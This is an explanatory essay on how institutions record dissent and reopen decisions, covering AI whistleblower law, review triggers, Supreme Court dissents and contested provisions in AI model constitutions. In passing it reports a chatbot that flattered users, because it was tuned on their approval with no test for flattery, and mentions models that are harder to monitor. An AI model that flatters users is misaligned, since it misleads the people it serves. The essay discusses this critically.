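California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". Because such a danger alone is enough, the law can protect an employee whose concern the company discussed and rejected.

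However, the risk must be catastrophic, which the act defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. At Tumbler Ridge, 35 people were killed or injured, which is below that threshold. An employee worried about a flattering chatbot would find it even harder to qualify.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger, and brief officers and directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings, though the company may provide both in practice. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual anonymised report on what employees have disclosed to the state, which could give outsiders their first official figures.

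Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 whistleblowing directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission had opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. The directive sometimes lets whistleblowers go public, for instance if nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report or if the danger is imminent, but the report must concern a breach of the law. An engineer in Paris may therefore be able to take a breach to a newspaper, while one in San Francisco can report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general even if it is lawful. Neither law does much to protect someone who thinks a lawful release is a bad idea but is likely to do only modest harm.

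The United States had no equivalent federal law when AIWI wrote its account of the Right to Warn letter in 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in Congress. It would void restrictive non-disclosure agreements, let whistleblowers take their cases to federal court instead of arbitration, and award double back pay. Transformer wrote in late 2025 that new federal protections were unlikely to pass soon. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

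Federal law can discourage internal reporting. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report breaches of securities law, does not cover retaliation against those who told only their employer. An employee who first gives the company a chance to reconsider may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator.

### Why companies keep the last word

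OpenAI says it needs confidentiality to protect trade secrets and because its technology is important to national security. Anthropic may also redact its Risk Reports to protect privacy or to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. In July 2026 it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all regular staff and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, partly because the company is growing. Executives also fear that staff will release secrets and call it whistleblowing, according to Transformer. Leaks can also hinder critics. The three former OpenAI employees complained that a press report about models that are harder to monitor had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such models.

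Companies also have reasons to leave the final decision to executives. Staff disagree about safety all the time, and there would be few releases if any of them could veto one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, let leaders decide without the Safety Advisory Group so that the group could not "filibuster". Executives can also use their authority to be cautious. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

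These are good arguments for letting an executive overrule an objection and for keeping some objections from the public, but they do not justify failing to record one. A company could record the objection, the reply and the name of the person who decided, and show the file to its directors and outside reviewers without revealing anything to competitors. Anthropic already sends staff criticism of its Risk Reports to its board. A company could also publish the objections to a model after retiring it, when fewer technical details would still need protection.

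## Rules that reopen a decision when evidence changes

An objection in a company's files or a regulator's archive matters again only if someone has a reason to reread it. Some institutions leave this to chance, while others have rules that allow or require them to reconsider a decision. These rules differ mainly in what triggers a review.

| What sets off a review | Who can invoke it | What happens next | How it tends to fail |
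|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody needs to | Members vote to keep, change or withdraw the rule, or it lapses | Members renew the rule without rereading old objections |
| New information | Any participant may ask, and the chair decides | The group discusses the question again | The chair decides that the information is not new |
| An event or measurement named in advance | Whoever watches for it | The institution must reconsider by a deadline | Nobody measures, or the measure misses the harm |
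| A later body's own choice | Whoever can bring that body a case | The later body decides afresh and may adopt the old dissent | Decades pass, and the result depends on who sits there by then |

### Review dates and sunset clauses

ISO reviews each of its standards within five years of publication. National bodies have twenty weeks to vote on whether to confirm the standard, revise it or withdraw it. Normally, a simple majority of the P-members that vote decides. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, came out in December 2023, so its review is due by the end of 2028. A national body that lost an argument in 2023 can raise it again at that review without having to persuade anyone to reopen the question. Comments that the secretary marked "noted for future consideration" should also come up then.

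Confirming a standard takes one vote, however, while revising it can take years of drafting. National bodies can also vote to confirm without checking whether an old objection has proved correct. Five years is a long time in AI: ChatGPT was barely a year old when ISO and the IEC published 42001.

CEN's *Review of European Standards* sets the same interval but lets several bodies, including any CEN member and the European Commission, ask for an earlier review. A national standards body that voted against EN 18286 can therefore ask for a review before 2031 without finding a government willing to make an Article 11 objection. But CEN does not separately review standards it adopted unchanged from ISO. If ISO confirms one, CEN treats it as confirmed too, so a European objection has to succeed at ISO, where most members are not European.

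Laws can also have review dates. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the Commission to assess once a year whether to change the list of banned practices. This gave people who had lost the argument over what to ban a regular chance to raise it again. The Commission can meet the requirement by deciding to change nothing.

A sunset clause is stricter, because the rule expires on a set date unless somebody renews it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Its supporters had to win a second vote, which its opponents only had to prevent. If the university approved the chatbot for one year, the ten members in favour would have to make their case again once a year's results were available. But a committee that runs out of time could end a service that works, and a committee that renews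 every year out of habit gets no benefit from the clause.

### The W3C's rule on new information

Under the W3C's *Process Document* (2023), a chair may reopen a decision when somebody presents new information. This includes further technical information, emails from people who could not attend the meeting, and emails from attendees who chose not to speak, perhaps for cultural reasons or because they wanted to consult colleagues.

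The last example is unusually generous. A nurse who said nothing while eight colleagues praised the chatbot could email the chair the next morning, and the email would count as new information even though the nurse had known its contents all along. The chair may then reopen the decision but is not required to. If the decision is reopened, the chair should record that, and must do so if a participant asks.

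The working group responsible for HTML, the language of web pages, found gaps in this rule. In December 2010 Carlson (2010) pointed out on the group's bug tracker that it allowed chairs to reopen a decision but did not explain what happened next. Two months later O'Connor (2011), who worked at Apple, worried that people would reopen divisive issues merely by elaborating on what the group already knew. O'Connor wanted the group to reopen an issue only if three independent and established participants said they would have decided differently had they known the new facts.

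One of the chairs, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, replied that the W3C left this judgment to chairs. To make it, he first asked whether the information was really new, then whether it would have been important to the original decision. As the work advanced, the information had to be "more and more compelling." That is sensible for a specification that browser makers are already building, but evidence about harm tends to arrive late, when decisions are hardest to reopen.

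In May 2011 the group added a procedure to its written policy, which Stachowiak (2011) drafted. A member who wants to reopen a decision sends the mailing list the new information and a revised proposal based on it. Other members can then try to refute the information. The chairs reopen the issue only if the information and proposal, if unrefuted, would probably have been enough to change the decision materially. If the chairs reopen it, the group calls for alternative proposals, though it may have to wait for the next version of the specification.

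The policy's one example of suitable information is information "of the type identified by the decision itself as relevant". A group can therefore say, when it decides, what would change its mind. People still argued over whether that information had been supplied. In one dispute, the chairs invited anyone who wanted to revisit a March 2011 decision to supply the information that the decision had identified as relevant. A participant answered that it was already in a comment on the bug tracker, but Ruby, a co-chair, disagreed that this was what the chairs had requested. The people who judged whether the information was new had also made the original decision.

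The nurse would face the same difficulty. When the filter misses its first crisis message, the chair can say that the committee already considered that risk. The argument is old, but the missed message is a new fact, so Cotton's second question is the one that matters. Would knowing about this message have made a difference when the committee voted?

### Events and measurements named in advance

Medical researchers avoid much of this argument by deciding, before a large trial begins, how big a difference between the groups would justify stopping early. An independent board then checks the results at intervals. SPRINT, the trial that later supported the JNC 8 minority on blood pressure, stopped early after its main result crossed its preset boundary at two checks in a row.

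The chatbot committee could set a similar trigger. Each month, a counsellor would read the messages the filter passed on and a random sample of those it did not. If the filter had missed more than one in twenty crisis messages, the committee would have to meet within two weeks.

Without the sample, the trigger would hardly ever go off, because nobody reads the messages that the filter misses. The committee could also choose the wrong measure, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o when it counted users' approval and had no test for flattery. When there are few messages, the trigger could go off by chance. In a term with ten crisis messages, a single miss would exceed the limit, and a good filter that misses only 2% would miss at least one about 18% of the time. A committee that likes the chatbot may also be tempted to raise the limit after seeing the results, much as engineers came to accept damage to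 the space shuttle's seals.

Few AI rules seem to include triggers for reopening a decision when evidence changes. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) proposes such triggers for AI systems that cities use to assess and redesign streets. The proposal includes logs of disagreement, events that would require a city to commission the system again, and contract clauses on updates and expiry. Mushkani includes the logs because, in his studies in Montréal, discussion brought residents closer on some criteria for judging streets but did not remove their disagreements.

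### When a review is worth its cost

A committee that has no trigger, or has to choose one, needs to know how much evidence justifies a review. Let *p* be the probability that the objection is right, *L* the loss that changing the decision would avoid if the objection is right, and *C* the cost of a review. The committee should reopen the decision when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. It can measure *L* and *C* in money or staff hours, as long as both use the same unit.

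Suppose that when the committee votes, it gives the nurse's forecast a 5% chance of being right. If the nurse is right, a change would avoid a loss of 100, and a review costs 10. The expected benefit of a review is 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than its cost, so the committee is right to close the question.

Then a counsellor finds a missed crisis message, which is four times as likely to happen if the nurse is right as if the majority is. The committee can update its 5% estimate by converting it to odds of 1 to 19 and multiplying by four. The new odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The expected benefit is now about 17, and the committee should reopen the decision. A second, independent incident of the same kind raises the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%.

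After the first incident, the majority is still probably right. Its members can agree to a review without conceding that the nurse is right, because in this example a review is worthwhile once the objection has a 10% chance of being correct. A committee that waits until the objection looks more likely than not would not start a review after either incident.

Suppose the majority expects the filter to miss 2% of crisis messages and the dissenting nurse expects 8%. Each miss is then four times as likely under the nurse's estimate as under the majority's. Each catch favors the majority only slightly, because the two sides expected catches 98% and 92% of the time, so it takes about 22 catches to offset one miss. A committee that hears only about misses will therefore reopen the decision too often, and one that hears only the total number of messages handled will never reopen it.

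The result is sensitive to the ratio. A chair who thinks the incident is only twice as likely if the nurse is right would get a probability of 9.5% and leave the question closed. Since the chair probably voted with the majority, both sides should write down their expected error rates before the service starts. The incidents must also be independent. Two misses during one software fault are closer to one piece of evidence than two, so the probability should stay near 17%.

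Other changes can make a review less worthwhile. If the university will replace the chatbot in three months anyway, *L* may fall from 100 to 25, and a 17% probability no longer justifies a review. If the committee would recognise a correct objection only half the time, the expected benefit after one incident drops to about 9, and the committee should wait for a second incident. If the majority gives the nurse no chance of being right, no evidence can change its view, because any multiple of zero is zero.

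These numbers are guesses, and a committee could adjust them until they supported whatever it wanted. The calculation is still useful because it makes members say which guess they dispute. A member who opposes a review has to argue that the incident is weak evidence, that little is at stake, or that the review would cost too much.

### What a recorded objection must contain

The record needs a prediction, an observation that would confirm it and someone responsible for watching. In the nurse's entry, the prediction would be a miss rate above 5% in the first year, which the counsellor's monthly sample would test. The head of the counselling service would report the count each term. This duty should belong to the post because its holder may leave.

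The majority should add the error rate it expects, 2%, to the same entry. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a 4% error rate supports the nurse's prediction or the majority's.

Many good objections don't meet the last requirement, that someone has the job of checking them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's forecast about Encrypted Media Extensions was clear, for example, but nobody was assigned to check it. The minority on the blood pressure panel was luckier, because the dissent's first author was helping to lead a relevant trial.

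A review date suits the student representative's objection better. No observation could confirm the objection, but the committee's membership and opinions may have changed by that date. The complaint about late papers needs neither a date nor a measurement, because the committee could have postponed the vote by a week.

### When a later court takes up a dissent

Courts handle losing arguments about values better than committees do. US Supreme Court justices who lose a vote can publish a dissent in the same volume as the decision. The dissent has no legal force, and no date or event obliges anyone to return to it. A later Court can adopt its reasoning, but only if somebody brings a suitable case, at least four of the nine justices agree to hear it, and a majority is willing to depart from the earlier ruling. Ruth Bader Ginsburg described the dissenter as "writing for a future age" (quoted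 in New Jersey State Bar Foundation, 2025).

The most famous example is *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law requiring separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that the Constitution is "color-blind" and predicted that the decision would prove as harmful as the Court's 1857 ruling in *Dred Scott*, which had denied citizenship to Black Americans. In Literary Hub's *Just How Partisan Is the Supreme Court*, the legal historian Melvin Urofsky finds no evidence that the dissent made much of an impression at the time.

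Half a century later, Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregation, used to read passages of Harlan's dissent aloud to colleagues, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2022). His team quoted it prominently in its brief for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Court ruled against segregated schools. Urofsky (2007) writes in *Introduction* that the dissent "carried the day". The outcome Harlan wanted did prevail, but the Court's opinion in *Brown* rested mainly on the harm that segregation did to children in schools, and did not declare the Constitution colour-blind. The dissent was still available after 58 years because every law library had a copy, and it became useful when lawyers looked for it.

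Harlan's success is not typical. The political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson studied 5,795 dissents from 1937 to 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*. Of these, 923 (16%) later received at least one non-negative citation in a majority opinion. The share that became law is probably much lower, because a majority can cite a dissent for a minor point.

A stricter count would start with the decisions that the Court later overruled. *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court* (Smelcer, 2015) identified 288 dissents in such cases. Even that figure includes dissents that the later majority ignored, and others whose reasoning it rejected while reaching a similar result. The longest gap between a dissent and the overruling was 59 years. Overruling is rare, and Quartz's *Fewer than 2% of Supreme Court rulings are ever overturned* adds that three quarters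 of the overturned rulings were less than 40 years old.

Some dissents later become law almost word for word. In 1986 the Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy, and Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. When the Court reversed itself in 2003, the majority quoted Stevens at length and held that his analysis "should have been controlling" in 1986. Legislatures can also take up a dissent. Feldman, in *Empirical SCOTUS*, describes members of Congress citing Ginsburg's dissent in an unequal pay case while debating the law that overturned the decision. In the Court's majority opinions from 2016 to 2018, Feldman counted 83 citations of earlier dissents and 111 of concurrences, in which a judge agrees with the result but gives separate reasons.

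Careful writing slightly increases a dissent's influence. Smelcer analysed 180 of the dissents and found that later majorities were more likely to discuss the clearer ones and those that drew on more legal authorities. Hinkle and Nelson found that distinctive and negative emotional language was also associated with more influence. Their example is Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's 1983 dissent, which proposed a test for abortion laws that the Court adopted in 1992. The Court discarded that test in 2022. Adoption into law therefore does not prove a dissent correct, because it depends on a majority that may not last.

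Whether a dissent eventually wins seems to depend more on outside events. Feldman quotes the legal scholar David Cole, who thinks history decides which dissents win, not the power of their arguments. Krishnakumar's *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent* describes dissents that became famous after the public had already turned against the old ruling. An AI company or a university could not get people to reuse old dissents just by publishing them. Courts have a constant supply of new cases, brought by people with a strong interest in finding old arguments, while hardly anyone has such an interest in the minutes of a task force.

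Smelcer points out that a court adopting a dissent has usually never seen the dissent's rule in operation. An institution that adopts an AI rule it once rejected is usually in the same position. The university's records show how often the chatbot fails, but not what would have happened to the same students under the rejected plan.

### A constitution with minority wording

Some AI developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to preserve disagreement in such a document. The proposal is for publicly backed national models, with Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined.

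A provision is settled when the body agrees on the text without a material objection. Commitments based on human rights, and hard limits on what the model may do, are settled from the start. A provision is underdetermined when the body deliberately leaves the question open, for instance because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

For a contested provision, the document contains a main version and one or more minority versions, and notes who proposed each, when and why. The minority version has the same standing as the main one. The body that writes the main version must also write the others, because a separate, less skilled group might draft them badly and the minority would lose the argument again. At each scheduled review, the body can mark a provision as settled again if the disagreement has ended, or make the minority version the main one.

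This resembles a published court dissent with a review date attached, so nobody has to wait for a lawsuit to reopen the decision. It also lets outsiders audit the process. If the same community is in the minority in version after version, they have reason to suspect that somebody has captured the process, which they could not discover from the winning texts alone.

It is less clear how the model would handle a contested provision, because Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the people who train and deploy it. The model might describe the range of reasonable positions, follow the main version unless a particular user group has chosen another, or refer the matter to a human. If the developer always picks the main version, users will see no effect from giving the versions equal standing on paper.

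Anyone seeking contested status must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that a constituency shares it and not just a few individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The student representative might qualify by showing that many students share the view that people in distress deserve a human. The nurse would not qualify, because a filter's error rate is a factual question.

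Suppose a member objects to a provision that lets a model discuss drug doses with users who say they are doctors, because the member expects people to lie. Evidence could settle that question in a year or two, so the provision does not count as contested. The body would presumably mark it settled, although the evidence does not yet exist. Most forecasts about AI safety would also not count as contested, because evidence could settle them later.

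There is good reason not to let the body mark factual questions as contested. A vocal group might win equal standing for a false claim about vaccines, and the model would present it as one reasonable position among several. But the body could keep one main text and attach the forecast to it, along with the observation that would trigger a review of the provision. Beltoft and colleagues do not propose this, though they do want every statement to have a traceable justification, which would be a natural place for the forecast.

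### Whether reopening costs too much finality

People plan around decisions, and a rule that anyone can reopen gives them less to plan around. In the 1930s the federal judge Evan Evans asked lawyers and judges what they thought of dissenting opinions and got replies that were almost entirely hostile. One lawyer wrote that a dissent was always an attack on the court's decision and took away the respect that courts need. Evans (1938), in *The Dissenting Opinion*, then asked law professors, who were enthusiastic. (After hearing Evans speak about the letters, numerous lawyers came up to say that they favoured dissents.)

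Justice Antonin Scalia later argued the reverse, that when a decision turns out to be a terrible mistake, people respect the Court more if they know that some justices saw the danger. Neither side had measured public respect. Reliance is a better objection. The Congressional Research Service lists reliance among the reasons the Supreme Court may keep even a flawed precedent, since people and companies have arranged their affairs around that precedent. Companies that paid for certification under ISO/IEC 42001 have relied on that standard in a similar way. Their costs reduce *L* in the calculation and, if large enough, can make it right to leave a mistaken rule alone.

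Justice Louis Brandeis thought it usually mattered more that a rule of law "be settled than that it be settled right", but he made an exception for constitutional questions, which legislatures can hardly correct. The same reasoning suggests that a body needs a reopening rule less when others can easily correct its decisions. A committee that lecturers can overrule in their own courses, for example, would need one less than the body behind a harmonised standard. In practice, sustained complaint may also lead an institution to reconsider a settled rule. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, found that criticism by lower courts and lawyers predicted the Supreme Court's departures from precedent better than whether the case was constitutional.

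A trigger named in advance keeps a decision settled better than a general promise to consider new information. The chatbot's supporters would know that a miss rate above 5% reopens the decision, and the chair could cite that limit when refusing other requests to reopen it. But the limit would have to cover the main risks, and a university would still need something like the W3C's rule for harms that nobody listed.

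### Objections written to win later

A losing member can also write an objection to help win the next round. In *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority*, Baird and Jacobi (2009) argue that dissenting justices signal to future litigants how to reframe a case so that it splits the existing majority, for instance as a dispute over federal and state powers. This isn't dishonest, and it may improve the next case. In a committee, the equivalent would be a reopening trigger so easy to meet that the decision is certain to come back. For example, a member who dislikes the chatbot could predict that at least one student will complain about it in the first year.

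The calculation prevents that trick. Everybody expects at least one complaint, which is as likely if the chatbot is good as if it is bad, so the odds stay at 1 to 19 and the committee has no reason to meet. An objector gains only by predicting something the majority does not expect, and risks being visibly wrong.

### Manufactured doubt

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), describe how a small group of scientists with industry and political ties contested the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. A 1969 tobacco company memo summarized the method: "Doubt is our product." A permanent right to reopen decisions could help such a campaign.

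Beltoft and colleagues tested a crude version of this in a simulation. A thousand simulated citizens proposed provisions and challenged existing ones, and a committee of 50, half of them developers assumed to be honest, decided up to 20 items per round. Some citizens acted in bad faith. In some attacks they proposed harmful provisions, and in others they claimed that every provision they reviewed was contested.

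The fake claims did their damage by clogging the queue, not by making the committee worse at judging claims. When attackers filed fake claims, the final backlog averaged 2,737 items across all the levels of bad faith tested, and the committee granted only 46% of the claims of genuine disagreement. When attackers proposed harmful provisions instead, the backlog averaged 444 items and the committee granted 83%. Even with no attackers, the committee fell behind, finishing with 465 items in the queue.

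The main result is that the process withstands flooding by up to 80% of citizens. This result is based on how much harmful text entered the constitution. Flooding does not aim to add harmful text, so the measure barely reflects the minority claims that were lost. Giving developers three quarters of the seats made the process almost immune to bad citizens, but only because the simulation contained no bad developers.

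A rule based on predictions is harder to overwhelm with objections, because a recorded forecast takes no committee time until evidence arrives. If people filed a hundred objections, each with a 5% chance of being right and the same costs as the nurse's, none would justify a review on the day it was filed. The committee would still have to limit how many measurements it pays for. It could ask objectors with similar forecasts to agree on one test or to use data the university already collects.

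Requiring objectors to name a confirming observation also makes it harder to do what the tobacco companies did, which was to keep calling for more research without committing to a result that would satisfy them. An objector who has to state what would confirm a forecast has usually also stated what would count against it.

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann oppose attempts to screen out bad-faith dissent. They argue that the usual tests, including dissenters' motives, their breaches of scientific standards and the kind of unequal risk that Biddle and Leuschner emphasise, do not reliably separate harmful from useful dissent and may silence the useful kind. If they are right, it is better to ask the same of every objector. The nurse and an employee of the chatbot's vendor would both have to supply a prediction and a test, and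 nobody would need to judge their sincerity.

Objectors could still manufacture evidence, for example by sending the chatbot messages designed to slip past the filter. This is another reason to count misses only in a random sample of real messages. Abuse is more likely to come from those who want to keep the decision. In the cases Oreskes and Conway describe, doubt mostly served to stop governments from acting on new evidence, and a vendor facing a review could likewise explain away each missed message as a special case. To guard against that, the committee can agree before launch on what counts as a miss and choose someone to do the counting who works for neither the vendor nor the objectors.
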